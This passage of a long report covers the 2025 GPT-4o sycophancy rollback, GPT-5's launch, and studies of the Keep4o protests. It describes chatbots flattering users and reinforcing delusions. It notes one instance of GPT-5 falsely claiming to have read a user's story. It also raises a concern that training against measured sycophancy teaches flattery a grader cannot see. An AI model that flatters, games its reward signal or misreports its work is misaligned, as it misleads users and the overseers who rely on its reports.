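There was good reason to doubt that the rollback had fully fixed the sycophancy. According to the Times, OpenAI had gone back only as far as GG, one of the updates that Altman himself had blamed, so the rollback removed what HH had added but not the habits that had drawn complaints before HH existed. The DeepLearning.AI article instead names a version from November 2024, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that it went back to the previous version.

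### What OpenAI promised

The table lists the five promises in OpenAI's two posts that users were most likely to notice or benefit from.

| Promise | How outsiders could check it | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| Problems with behavior or personality can block a launch, even when A/B tests look good | Only if OpenAI discloses a launch that it held back | OpenAI had arranged no independent verification of its fixes by 30 July 2025, according to Georgetown Law |
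| Sycophancy tests before launch | By reading any scores that OpenAI publishes | OpenAI published scores for GPT-5 in August 2025 |
| An opt-in "alpha" test for interested users | By watching for invitations | OpenAI promised this only "in some cases" |
| Announcements of even subtle updates, with known limitations | By comparing the release notes with what users notice | In August 2025 OpenAI removed older models from consumer accounts without a notice period |
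| A choice of default personalities | By opening the settings | OpenAI introduced preset personalities alongside GPT-5 in August 2025 |

The promise about blocking launches matters most, because it addresses the decision that OpenAI called wrong. OpenAI committed to stopping a launch based on "qualitative signals", which would include a tester's sense that something is off. It did not say how strong the doubts must be or who decides. The promise is also almost impossible to verify from outside, since a launch that never happens usually leaves no public trace. The test for sycophancy is easier to check, and within days of the rollback a developer, Tim Duffy, had published his own small benchmark, syco-bench.

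The choice of personalities was the easiest promise to keep, but it has the least to do with sycophancy. Jang described the plan on Reddit, in replies quoted by TechRadar's *ChatGPT could have multiple preset personalities*. Her team wanted a default that everyone could tolerate, though she admitted this was "not feasible but we need to get somewhere". They also wanted a few presets, which would be easier to grasp than "30 sliders on traits". Presets change only the tone, so ChatGPT could approve the dog groomer's loan as readily with a blunt preset as with a friendly one.

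OpenAI said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction, but neither post included a commitment to stop using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal, or to contact people who had received the replies it now considered a safety concern. The Georgetown brief includes the question of how, if at all, the company had informed those people. By then OpenAI had acknowledged that many people used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not previously treated as a primary focus.

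### Why the test users had liked it

The public mocked a model that users in OpenAI's A/B test had preferred, possibly because these were different people. Jang said some users enjoyed the outgoing, emoji-rich manner and found it inspiring for brainstorming and design, while others found it cringeworthy. People who post about AI on X are not a representative sample of ChatGPT's users, and satisfied users had no reason to post. The posts are even less representative because people pick the most absurd replies they can find or provoke.

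People may also have used the model for different things. Lambert wondered whether the new version was a far better assistant for most tasks and failed only at personal reflection and debate. If so, the same person could have rated it highly for a packing list and been appalled by its advice about her marriage. An average over all conversations would mostly reflect routine tasks like the packing list.

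Kelsey Piper, a senior writer at Vox, offered another explanation. She guessed that people prefer the more flattering answer when they compare two, but come to hate flattery when it is everywhere. She compared the episode to New Coke, the sweeter recipe that Coca-Cola introduced in 1985 after it won taste tests. The company brought back the old recipe within three months. Goldman's experience fits Piper's theory, since the compliments made her feel good until she began to wonder whether ChatGPT would ever tell her that an idea was second-rate. Any thumbs-up she had given before then would still have counted in the model's favor. But HH's test users reportedly came back more often, so they can't have tired of it quickly. OpenAI has not said how long the test ran.

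Screenshots also gave people information that no single user had. Praise is useful only if bad work is less likely to get it. Suppose 30 percent of business plans are good, and a model praises 90 percent of the good ones and 20 percent of the bad ones. A plan it praises then has about a 66 percent chance of being good. If the model praises every plan, that chance falls to 30 percent, and the praise gives no information about the plan's quality. A user can't tell from her own compliment which kind of model she has, but she can find out by seeing that strangers with ridiculous plans got the same praise.

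People also recognize flattery more easily when it is aimed at someone else. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, suggested in a post that Lambert quotes that sycophancy probably arises when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer. ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons collect ratings this way. On social media, by contrast, thousands of people judged answers to other people's prompts. Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, said that companies had trained chatbots to flatter because users reacted so badly to an honest analysis of their own personalities, The Decoder reported.

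Some of the anger may have had little to do with flattery. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, observed in *Personality and Persuasion* (One Useful Thing) that people reacted as if a friend had suddenly started acting strangely. Average ratings from an A/B test might not have shown this reaction either.

OpenAI could separate these explanations with data it already holds. If different people liked and disliked HH, some test users would have disliked it from the first day. If repeated exposure turned people against it, the same users' ratings would have fallen over time. Ratings sorted by topic would test Lambert's idea. OpenAI has published none of these figures. The effect of seeing other people's screenshots is the hardest to find in such data, because test users rated only their own conversations. It also best fits the speed of the reversal, from a successful test to public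 ridicule in a single weekend.

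## GPT-5 replaces GPT-4o and OpenAI brings it back, August 2025

The older GPT-4o that OpenAI restored in April still had habits that users had complained about, and the company had promised to test for sycophancy before future launches. It dealt with both in GPT-5, which it released on 7 August 2025. This time OpenAI changed the model's post-training. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report that accompanied the launch, acknowledges that a new system prompt changes a model's answers less than new post-training does.

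### How OpenAI trained GPT-5 to flatter less

OpenAI scored the model's responses for sycophancy in conversations that resembled real ChatGPT use. It then used that score as a reward signal, which made sycophantic answers less likely. In April, by contrast, the signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably pushed the model toward flattery.

The earlier example shows how this could work. With thumbs ratings at half the weight, the flattering reply scored 0.75 and the honest one 0.60. If OpenAI also subtracted 0.3 times a sycophancy score, which is 0.8 for the flattering reply and 0.1 for the honest one, the totals would become 0.51 and 0.57. The honest reply would then score higher, even though users' ratings would count as much as before. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI did not disclose the weight of the new signal.

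The company measured the result offline with messages that resembled real traffic and could draw out a bad response. It also ran early A/B tests and checked a random sample of answers to real users. The table compares GPT-4o with gpt-5-main, the fast model that replaced it, and gpt-5-thinking, the slower model for harder questions.

| Measurement | GPT-4o | gpt-5-main | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
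| Offline sycophancy score (lower is better) | 0.145 | 0.052 | 0.040 |
| Sycophancy in early live traffic, compared with GPT-4o | Baseline | 69% lower for free users, 75% lower for paid users | Not reported |

The offline sycophancy score fell by about 64 percent from GPT-4o to gpt-5-main, close to the fall in live traffic. The agreement is reassuring because OpenAI chose the offline messages to provoke bad answers, while the live sample came from ordinary use. The baseline was the most recent GPT-4o, not the widely mocked April version, so the improvement came on top of the rollback.

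OpenAI reported how much sycophancy fell in live use but not how common it had been. If 100 in every 1,000 of GPT-4o's answers were sycophantic, a 69 percent cut would leave about 31. If only 10 were, it would leave about 3, and many users might never notice the difference.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a long-running blog on AI, raised a more basic objection in *GPT-5s Are Alive*. He worried that training against measurable sycophancy teaches a model to flatter in ways people don't notice, which he considered more dangerous. He still thought that making the obnoxious flattery subtler was a large improvement in the short term. OpenAI's scores can't show whether his worry was right, because a grader can only count the flattery it recognizes.

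The scores also didn't show how much people would miss GPT-4o. OpenAI had a good estimate of how much less GPT-5 flattered users when it launched the model, but it wrote in the system card that it was still working on ways to measure emotional dependency, which was hard partly because dependency appeared to be rare.

### Everything that changed on 7 August

OpenAI described GPT-5 as "less effusively agreeable" than GPT-4o, according to Dataconomy's *GPT-5 debuts with new ChatGPT personalities to curb sycophancy* (2025). On the same day as this change in tone, OpenAI also changed how ChatGPT picked a model, which models people could use, and what happened when they reached their usage limits.

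A new component called the router, or "autoswitcher", decided whether the fast model or the reasoning model should answer. It based this choice on the type and difficulty of the conversation, the tools needed, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI kept training it on how people used ChatGPT, including which answers they preferred and when they switched models themselves. Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, reported that Altman had called the old model picker a "very confusing mess".

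The router replaced most of the model picker, and OpenAI retired eight models from ChatGPT, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and the reasoning model o3. Conversations started with a retired model reopened in the closest GPT-5 equivalent. Paying users could still choose between GPT-5 and GPT-5 Thinking, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, though some reports said the picker had gone altogether.

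Users also complained about usage limits. OpenAI switched them to a smaller "mini" model once they reached their message limit, and some subscribers wanted the unlimited use they had before, according to Ticong (2025) in *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*. OpenAI responded by doubling the limits for Plus users.

Among the smaller changes, GPT-5 could give a partial or general answer where an older model might have refused, an approach OpenAI called "safe completions". The launch also brought preset personalities, a better voice mode and improved memory. Three days before the launch, OpenAI had announced that ChatGPT would soon stop directly answering questions like "Should I break up with my boyfriend?" and would instead help users think them through.

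Then the router broke, so many people formed their first impression of GPT-5 while part of it wasn't working. Altman wrote the next day that the router had been out of action "for a chunk of the day", which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". He promised to adjust how it chose between models and to show users which one was answering (post reproduced in Willison, 2025).

### Why tone is hard to isolate

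A researcher who treated a complaint that GPT-5 was cold as evidence about its tone could easily be wrong, because the complaint might have had another cause. For example, a subscriber who wrote fiction with GPT-4o might have asked for the next scene on 7 August and got four flat sentences. OpenAI may have trained the new model to gush less, the router may have sent her request to the wrong model, or she may have hit her usage limit and got a mini version. She would probably have called the answer cold in every case.

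These causes are hard to separate because OpenAI changed almost everything for almost everyone within a day or two. Separating them would have required giving some users the new model with their old menu, and others GPT-4o with the router. OpenAI's early A/B tests of gpt-5-main may have come closer to a fair comparison, but the system card reported only their sycophancy results, not whether people liked the model.

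Commentators offered different explanations. Roytburg (2025), in *Sam Altman admits OpenAI 'totally screwed up' its GPT-5 launch*, attributed the outcry to the model's persona rather than to bugs or broken features. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* attributed OpenAI's decision to restore the older models to the router failure. William Falcon, the head of Lightning AI, told Goldman that people were upset because GPT-5 was "not noticeably better" than GPT-4.

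OpenAI's own results lend some support to Falcon's explanation. Without web access, gpt-5-main correctly answered 46 percent of the short factual questions in SimpleQA, compared with 44 percent for GPT-4o. The improvement was larger on prompts that resembled real ChatGPT conversations, where gpt-5-main gave 44 percent fewer answers with a major factual error than GPT-4o did. But people seldom notice that a model makes fewer errors, while a change in its manner is noticeable from the first line.

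The router failure can explain some of the complaints about quality, but it explains less well why so many people asked for GPT-4o by name. Altman announced the repair and the return of GPT-4o on the same day, so OpenAI didn't wait to see whether a working router would calm people down.

The loss of the menu itself probably affected fewer people than the protests suggested. According to figures from Altman that Willison quoted, the share of users who used a reasoning model on a given day rose after the launch from under 1 percent to 7 percent on the free plan, and from 7 percent to 24 percent on Plus. Before the launch, most people had used the default, GPT-4o, and that was the model they lost. The figures also show why OpenAI wanted a router, which got far more people to use the stronger models.

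A comparison by Surge AI, a company that supplies human ratings to AI developers, came closer to testing only the manner of the answers. Evaluators preferred GPT-4o's answers in 48 percent of cases and GPT-5's in 43 percent, with 9 percent ties. Surge AI called GPT-4o a "sycophantic friend" and GPT-5 a "polite professional", and evaluators marked both down for sounding like a self-help pamphlet.

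A gap of five points seems far too small to explain a revolt. But, as with the A/B test in April, the average may hide a minority with very strong feelings. Rating individual answers also can't reproduce the experience of losing a model after a year of daily conversations. (Researchers later studied the protesters' own reasons.)

Some people liked GPT-5's cooler manner. In *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer wrote that the model's "clinical" style had transformed their work, and was annoyed when "Great question!" began to appear in its answers. The developer used GPT-5 through OpenAI's API, which lets programmers connect their own software to its models, so they were judging the model without ChatGPT's router or menu. This is only one person's opinion, but it is one of the few not influenced by the other changes in ChatGPT.

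### The reversal, day by day

OpenAI took five days to put GPT-4o back in front of all paying users, and three more to announce a warmer GPT-5.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 7 August | GPT-5 launches, and older models disappear from each account as it arrives. The router fails for part of the day. |
| Friday 8 August | Altman answers questions on Reddit, promises GPT-4o to Plus subscribers and says the router is working again. |
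| Weekend of 9–10 August | GPT-4o returns for Plus users who turn on a "show legacy models" setting. Altman publishes his argument about attachment. |
| Tuesday 12 August | GPT-4o returns to the model picker by default for all paying users. |
| Friday 15 August | OpenAI announces a warmer GPT-5. |

Friday's Reddit session was meant to be about GPT-5, but complaints soon filled the thread. Altman maintained that the new model was better than the older ones in every respect. According to KnowTechie, he at first said only that OpenAI would consider letting Plus subscribers keep GPT-4o and was gathering data on the trade-offs. Around noon in California, he promised to do so, writing "ok, we hear you all on 4o" and adding that OpenAI would watch usage to decide how long to support it. *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025) recorded the comment six minutes after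 Altman posted it.

Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* dates the announcement to Sunday, but Willison and MacRumors' *ChatGPT Plus Users Can Keep Using GPT-4o After Complaints About GPT-5* (2025) both reported it on Friday. Sunday fits better with the rollout, which BGR's *ChatGPT Plus Users Get Access To More Legacy Models* places over the weekend. Some articles date Altman's 12 August post to 13 August, most likely because of time zones.

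From Tuesday 12 August, subscribers no longer had to look for GPT-4o in the settings. VentureBeat reported that the plans that got it back ranged from Plus, at $20 a month, to the enterprise and education plans. Another switch restored older models such as o3 and GPT-4.1. OpenAI had removed most of the model picker within the past week, and the new one had more controls. Subscribers could now choose between "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking" for GPT-5, with 3,000 messages a week in Thinking mode.

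Altman also pledged that if OpenAI retired GPT-4o, it would give "plenty of notice". He did not define "plenty", and the pledge did not commit OpenAI to keeping the model. Turley, the head of ChatGPT, went a little further and said the company would adopt a retirement schedule like the one it already had for business customers, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI pulling GPT-4o from ChatGPT felt like a free hit*.

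In August, OpenAI gave users 30 days' notice that it would retire Standard Voice, ChatGPT's older speaking mode. But on 9 September it postponed the retirement because the mode was "special to some folks", according to *ChatGPT — Release Notes*.

OpenAI released the warmer GPT-5 late on Friday 15 August. *GPT-5 is supposed to be nicer now* (Ha, 2025) reported that OpenAI described the changes as subtle and promised "small, genuine touches like 'Good question' or 'Great start,' not flattery". OpenAI's internal tests found no increase in sycophancy, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates GPT-5 tone to sound warmer after user feedback*.

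Like the praise in April, "Good question" is informative to the user only if the model reserves it for good questions. OpenAI's tests may well have been right, but their results depended on how its grader distinguished friendly phrases from flattery.

The update also didn't satisfy everyone who missed GPT-4o. According to Search Engine Journal, one user told Altman on X that the old model could "read the room" and that GPT-5 was aiming for a "surface-level" kindness.

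### Free users did not get it back

OpenAI restored GPT-4o only for paying users. Free users, who had also had it as their default model, had to stay with GPT-5 or subscribe. In a headline, Windows Central compared the earlier free access to a free hit that got people hooked before OpenAI put the model behind a $20 paywall.

Limiting GPT-4o to subscribers excluded nearly all of ChatGPT's users. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints* (2025) put weekly users at about 700 million and subscribers at about 5 million. The subscriber figure is uncertain, but even if the real number were five times as high, more than 96 percent of users would have had no access to GPT-4o.

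Limiting an older model to subscribers is an ordinary way to control costs, but it makes little sense as a safety measure, because a monthly payment doesn't show whether someone can use a flattering chatbot safely. A person who depended heavily on GPT-4o had more reason to pay for it than someone who used it for recipes. The paywall meant fewer people used the model, but those who remained may have been more attached to it on average.

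### Altman's argument about attachment

On Sunday 10 August, Altman wrote about the protests in a long post on X. He said some people's attachment to particular models felt "different and stronger" than attachment to earlier kinds of technology. According to TechRadar's *Sam Altman is 'uneasy' about the way people use ChatGPT*, OpenAI had been following this attachment closely for about a year. Altman also said that suddenly removing models people depended on "in their workflows" had been a mistake.

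That apology applied to the programmer whose routine had broken, but less obviously to the Reddit user, quoted by Roytburg, who described having "literally lost my only friend overnight". Altman discussed losses like the Reddit user's mostly as a question of risk.

Altman argued that ChatGPT should not reinforce delusions in someone who is mentally fragile. Most users can tell reality from fiction or role-play, but a small percentage cannot. He called user freedom a core principle, but said OpenAI also felt responsible for how it introduced technology with new risks. Kellogg (2025) reproduced this part of the post in *Bluesky Thread*. Altman thought it was fairly clear what to do in such extreme cases, but he worried more about subtler ones, such as people who feel better after talking to ChatGPT while it quietly nudges them away from their longer-term well-being, "however they define it".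 He said OpenAI would generally "treat adult users like adults", which would sometimes include pushing back on them.

The argument is sensible but hard to apply. If well-being is whatever the user says it is, someone who says GPT-4o helps with her anxiety has given OpenAI a good reason to let her keep it. To overrule her, the company would need to know something about her life that she doesn't. It would have to follow people for months to find that out, and OpenAI said its measures of dependency were still immature.

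The argument also didn't determine what OpenAI did that week. It supports giving GPT-4o to most adults and being careful with a few, but OpenAI gave the model to every subscriber and no free users. Altman's principles might have justified checking how a person was using GPT-4o, or adding safeguards to the model, but he announced neither when it returned.

At a dinner with reporters later that week, Altman was blunter about the launch. "I think we totally screwed up some things on the rollout", he said, adding that the company had learned a lesson about moving so many people to a new model all at once. He did not say that GPT-5 should have flattered people more.

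Altman also estimated that "way under" 1 percent of users had an unhealthy relationship with ChatGPT. One percent of 700 million users is 7 million, and a tenth of that is 700,000. He did not explain how he reached the estimate, so it is hard to assess.

### The critics' replies

Critics doubted that OpenAI could weigh these interests fairly. Futurism's *Leave 4o Alone* argued that the company was caught between its commercial interest in keeping users hooked and a growing public relations disaster over reports of delusions. Altman could reply that a company that only wanted to hook people would be unlikely to make a less flattering model its default, as OpenAI had just done. OpenAI quickly brought GPT-4o back, which weakens that reply but does not refute it.

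*Adam Newgas's Shortform*, a discussion thread, describes two lessons OpenAI might take from the protests. It might conclude that sycophancy is frightening and work hard to avoid it, or that much of a model's popularity depends on sycophancy rather than quality. The thread also compares OpenAI to a cigarette company that realizes its product is harming people, cuts them off, and then gives in when they protest.

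As the cigarette comparison shows, demand for GPT-4o didn't prove that the model was good for people. But the comparison holds only if the typical user was addicted, and the evidence available that weekend didn't show this. According to Platformer, the Wall Street Journal had analyzed 96,000 ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online, and found dozens in which the chatbot made delusional or otherworldly claims to users who seemed to believe them. Those cases are serious, but they are a tiny share of the conversations examined, and people don't post a random sample of their chats.

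Other critics thought the harm came from the cut-off itself. Casey Fiesler, a professor whose comments Willison summarized, agreed that ChatGPT should be more careful with life advice, but pointed out that losing it without warning could hurt someone who already relied on it. Fast Company thought that OpenAI had deliberately reduced the chatbot's emotional intelligence, and noted that not doing so could have damaged the company legally.

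Casey Newton, who writes Platformer and whose boyfriend works at OpenAI's rival Anthropic, wanted AI companies to give people at least several months to move from one model to another, except where a model risks catastrophic harm. He described a mock funeral that about 200 people held in San Francisco on 2 August for Claude 3, a family of models that Anthropic had shut off after two months' notice. They gave eulogies but did not revolt as GPT-4o's users did. The notice may not explain the milder reaction, because Anthropic has far fewer users than ChatGPT. Still, the case suggests that people can become attached to other companies' models too, and that a company can retire a model without taking everyone by surprise.

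Newton's proposal fits Altman's two concerns better than what OpenAI did. It would have let the company make GPT-5 the default on 7 August, keep GPT-4o available for a fixed period, and use that time to find out who still used it and why. The drawback is that users would have had a few more months of a model that OpenAI said had sometimes failed to recognize delusion and emotional dependency.

### Did people cancel?

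Many users threatened to leave. According to Ticong, several people said during the Reddit session that they had cancelled their subscriptions in protest. One Reddit post that accused OpenAI of a historic "bait-and-switch" and ended its title with "I'm done" received 10,000 upvotes. However, people could upvote the post without cancelling, and nobody outside OpenAI could check whether those who said they had cancelled had done so.

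OpenAI published no figures for cancellations that month. Altman said that API use had doubled within 48 hours and that ChatGPT had reached new highs in daily users, according to *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman is Very Worried*. Both numbers could rise while some subscribers left, because the API serves developers and the vast majority of ChatGPT's daily users don't pay.

Even many cancellations would have reduced OpenAI's revenue only slightly. SiliconANGLE reported that the company expected its annualized revenue to pass $20 billion by the end of 2025. If all 10,000 people who upvoted that post had cancelled a $20-a-month plan, OpenAI would have lost $2.4 million a year, or about 0.01 percent of that. Only a day after the launch, Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back. By then OpenAI could have seen people turning off their renewals, but not how many would stay away. He may have feared a much larger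 loss, or damage to ChatGPT's reputation, but OpenAI has released nothing that shows which. It also did not say in August how many subscribers chose GPT-4o after it returned, or how many of those who had cancelled came back.

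## What the protesters said they had lost

The campaign to bring back GPT-4o became known as Keep4o, after the hashtag people used on X. In August 2025 reporters quoted some of the saddest and angriest posts, but these can't show what most of the protesters wanted. They may have missed the model's warmth, its usefulness for their work, or the freedom to choose it. OpenAI could restore the warmth with a friendlier model, the usefulness with a more capable one, and the choice with a menu. Researchers have since classified tens of thousands of posts to find out which loss mattered most.

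### A companion, and sometimes a colleague

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) is the closest study of the first days. X's search tool returned 1,482 English posts with the hashtag for 6 to 14 August 2025, from 381 accounts. Two researchers read every post and checked it against ten descriptions, such as treating ChatGPT as a companion or relying on it to get work done. About 27 percent of the posts expressed what Lai calls relational attachment, 13 percent practical dependence, and 6.3 percent both.

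Some users who were attached to the chatbot had named it. "Without the 4o, he's not Rui," one wrote. Another regretted not having said goodbye to Hugh, an "emotional support cryptid", and a third credited GPT-4o with saving them from anxiety and depression. One user who depended on the model for work, as a partner in a creative business, called its removal without notice a huge blow.

Most of the 13 percent of posts that Lai coded as practical dependence seem to have been about something close to validation. Only 55 posts, or 3.7 percent of all posts, were about productivity, while 143 were about feeling respected, confident or understood. These two groups, plus a single post about relying on the model for decisions, seem to account for the whole 13 percent.

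The 27 percent relational share may also be too low. The coders found the idea that ChatGPT is more than a tool in 489 posts, or 33 percent, the most of any of the ten descriptions. The scheme lists this idea under relationships, but its share alone is larger than the 27 percent total, so Lai apparently left it out. Including it would raise the relational share to at least 34 percent.

Attachment may have been even more common among Japanese users. In *The GPT-4o Shock*, Naito (2025) compared 74 Japanese and 76 English posts from 8 and 9 August, more than 90 percent of them from X. Naito used only those two days because OpenAI was changing GPT-5 without announcing every change, and people who posted later might have been reacting to a different model. Attachment appeared in 78 percent of the Japanese posts and 38 percent of the English ones. English speakers more often joked, insulted someone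 or criticized the company. Naito attributes the difference to culture, citing a theory that East Asians tend to define themselves through their relationships and Westerners as individuals.

A gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance, but culture is only one possible cause. The two groups may have used ChatGPT for different things, or the search terms may have brought up different communities in each language. The coding also depended partly on one person's judgment, because Naito and GPT-5 each classified the posts and Naito alone settled the disagreements. Ambiguous posts went into the category with the stronger emotion, which would tend to raise the attachment figures.

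The reported agreement between the two coders is also inconsistent. Naito gives a kappa of 0.82, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But Naito also reports that the coders disagreed on 18 percent of posts, which would give a kappa of about 0.70 with categories this uneven. The 0.82 is probably the share of posts on which they agreed.

Wu covered a much longer period, from August 2025 to March 2026, with 61,846 original posts by 6,270 accounts in 38 languages. The busiest weeks came around GPT-4o's final retirement in February 2026, so Wu's figures describe the later campaign as much as the first protests. Wu used GPT-4o mini to classify the posts. Of the 57,419 that were clear enough to classify, 22,879 gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o. A post could count toward two reasons.

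| Reason for keeping GPT-4o | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust and a continuing relationship | 36.7% |
| Interaction style and quality of answers | 30.6% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29.2% |
| No equivalent alternative | 28.2% |
| Wider public or ethical value | 25.2% |
| Personal support and shared history | 11.4% |

These reasons are hard to separate. Of the posts that cited personal support or shared history (a category that includes help with work), 63 percent also cited trust and a continuing relationship. For example, someone who spent a year writing a novel with GPT-4o may not be able to tell the loss of a colleague from the loss of a friend.

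Wu has so far published reliability checks only for the reasons, on a sample of 200 posts. The labels from five language models agreed fairly well, with kappas between 0.64 and 0.76 for the six reasons in the table. Between the models' majority label and one human researcher's label, kappa ranged from 0.52 for personal support to 0.80 for the lack of an alternative, with 0.62 for trust. This agreement is good enough to show that all six reasons were common, but not to rank reasons only one or two points apart. Wu concludes that companies should give users a formal role in decisions about retiring models, which is close to what many of the protesters wanted.

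Only 2.3 percent of the classifiable posts in this sample were mainly about alternatives, such as other chatbots or ways to reach GPT-4o through the API. Lai explains a similar pattern in the August posts by how people thought of their companions. The researcher Jaime Banks found that when the companion app Soulmate closed, some users tried to recreate their companion on another service, while others grieved as they would over a death. People who believed that Rui existed only in GPT-4o could not move him to another service.

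A simpler explanation is that people who have happily switched to another chatbot have little reason to keep posting under a hashtag that calls for GPT-4o's return. The 2.3 percent figure therefore can't measure how many people left.

### Was GPT-5 worse at the job?

*Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) analyzes 668,063 posts from 20 Reddit forums about AI, written between October 2022 and December 2025, rather than starting from a protest hashtag. It compares the 46 days before each OpenAI release with the 46 days after. After GPT-5, the share of negative posts rose by 10.3 percentage points and the share of positive posts fell by 3.5 points. No other OpenAI model since ChatGPT's launch had such a bad reception. Posts about OpenAI had been growing more negative for years, but that trend would explain less than one point of the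 rise in negative posts.

The complaints that grew most were about quality:

| Topic | Change in share of posts after GPT-5 |
|---|---|
| Performance had declined | +9.3 points |
| GPT-5 did not live up to the hype | +8.8 points |
| The new version was a downgrade | +7.4 points |
| OpenAI had removed features | +6.8 points |
| The model behaved inconsistently | +5.9 points |
| ChatGPT as a personal companion | −4.1 points |

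Some of these complaints probably reflect the broken router and the new usage limits. Others are about both the model's competence and its manner. In a post that Rahimzadeh and colleagues paraphrase, a fiction writer had lost both a capable critic and the feeling that someone was paying attention. The writer recalled that GPT-4o had noticed symbolism and irony without being asked, while GPT-5 made things up twice in one session and then falsely claimed to have read the story.

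The topic figures are less certain than the sentiment figures. Rahimzadeh and colleagues split the posts into 365 batches, had a language model list topics for each batch, and scored each post only against its own batch's list. A topic could therefore seem to grow because it appeared on more lists after the launch. The sentiment scores came from one classifier that applied the same three labels to every post and matched human annotators reasonably well on a sample of 150.

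Both sets of figures depend heavily on one forum, r/ChatGPT, which supplied about 86 percent of the OpenAI posts. The researchers also found forums by searching for the names of AI companies and chatbots, so they may have missed people who mourned GPT-4o in groups about AI companionship.

GPT-4o was not an instant favorite either. After its launch in May 2024, posts about the gap between what OpenAI had promised and what it delivered rose by 19.4 points, the largest jump of any topic in the study. People had watched a demonstration of live voice and video and then couldn't find those features in the app. Many of the August 2025 protesters must have come to love GPT-4o through using it, or because of the updates OpenAI made in between.

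The mood on Reddit partly recovered after GPT-5.1 came out. The negative share fell by 4.3 points, and complaints about removed features fell by 9.2 points. Rahimzadeh and colleagues describe this more as people calming down than as enthusiasm for the new model.

### Were the successors colder?

Many protesters called the newer models cold, robotic or soulless. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) tried to measure whether they were right. A clinical psychologist wrote fourteen scripts of ten messages each, in which a user was, for example, grieving, having panic attacks or falling in love with the chatbot. The researchers sent each script five times each to GPT-4o, o4-mini (a small reasoning model) and GPT-5-mini (a small version of GPT-5).

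An AI judge then scored all 2,100 answers from 1 to 10 on six qualities. Empathy meant recognizing, reflecting and validating the user's feelings. Crisis detection meant noticing signs of danger and responding suitably, and advice safety meant avoiding harmful advice and leaving clinical matters to professionals.

| Average score | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
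| Crisis detection | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Advice safety | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy were small enough to be due to chance, but the differences in crisis detection and advice safety were not. In one script, a 17-year-old described a history of self-harm early in the conversation. GPT-4o's average score for crisis detection fell to 3.6 at that point, while GPT-5-mini's never dropped below 7.8. GPT-4o did better with the user who had panic attacks, scoring 9.68 for advice safety to GPT-5-mini's 7.64.

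Keeman and Keeman conclude that users were wrong about what had changed. They suggest that GPT-4o's answers varied more and that people remembered the best ones. But o4-mini's empathy scores varied more than GPT-4o's, and nobody campaigned to save it. The researchers reply that few people chatted with o4-mini. That may be true, but they did not test what people remembered.

The comparison also used different models from the ones the protesters were talking about. The protesters missed GPT-4o as it was in ChatGPT, after a long series of updates. Keeman and Keeman tested GPT-4o through the API, where, as Wu notes, the latest fixed version dates from November 2024. They compared it with GPT-5-mini and o4-mini, but the default model that replaced GPT-4o was the full GPT-5.

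Keeman and Keeman say they tested default behavior, but they instructed all three models in the system prompt to "be warm, helpful, and honest about your limitations". Asking for warmth probably shrank the difference they were looking for.

The median empathy score was also 9 for every model, near the top of the scale, so the judge's scoring may have been too lenient to distinguish good answers from memorable ones. A company founded by the first author made the judge, and no human experts had checked its scores. The judge did not rate humor, playfulness or creative rapport, which many users may have had in mind when they said GPT-4o felt warm.

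The result makes it less likely that the explanation is that OpenAI's newer models could no longer respond with empathy when asked to. But it can't show that GPT-5 in ChatGPT was as warm as the GPT-4o people had been using. OpenAI decided to make GPT-5 warmer that month, which suggests it thought the complaint had some basis.

A fairer test would show people unlabeled answers from both ChatGPT models, each with its original system prompt, and ask which felt warmer. Outsiders can no longer run this test. The API once offered the GPT-4o version that ChatGPT was using at the time, but OpenAI removed it on 17 February 2026, according to Wu.

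### When someone takes a choice away

People may also protest because they resent being forced. The psychologist Jack Brehm set out a theory of this response, known as reactance, in 1966. People try to regain a freedom they thought they had when someone takes it away, and they may value the lost option more than before. A subscriber who had hardly noticed which model she was using could start to care about GPT-4o on the day it disappeared from the menu. According to Lai, later experiments suggest that people resist a limit more when somebody openly imposes it than when it simply arises.

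Some of the August posts fit this description well. One user wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," and called it a basic right. Another compared OpenAI to a tyrannical parent who snatches away a child's plate.

Lai tested the idea by using one word list to identify posts that mentioned a lost choice ("no option", "forced") and another to identify posts that talked about rights ("democracy", "consent"). Rights language appeared in 27.7 percent of the posts that mentioned lost choice and 14.9 percent of the others, a ratio of 1.85. Language of grief and betrayal showed no clear difference between the two groups. Lai concludes that losing the choice turned private complaints into a protest about rights.

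The evidence for this is thin, because nearly all of the difference comes from the most strongly worded posts. Where people said plainly that they could no longer choose, 14.6 percent used rights language, about the same as everyone else. Of the 31 posts that used coercive words such as "forced", 16 (51.6 percent) used rights language, compared with about 5 expected at the ordinary rate. The finding therefore depends on about 11 posts. Some of those may reflect an overlap in the word lists, since "consent" is on the rights list and "removed without consent" is one of the coercive phrases, so a post containing that phrase could count as both.

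The word list also missed about nine out of ten posts that human coders had marked as mentioning a lost choice. Based on Lai's accuracy figures, the coders must have marked about 45 percent of all posts this way if vague complaints about a sudden change are included, and about 23 percent as plainly about lost choice or coercion. They therefore judged more than 40 percent of the "other" posts in Lai's comparison to be about lost choice too. The comparison thus provides little evidence about reactance, but the coders' judgments are good evidence that control mattered to many protesters.

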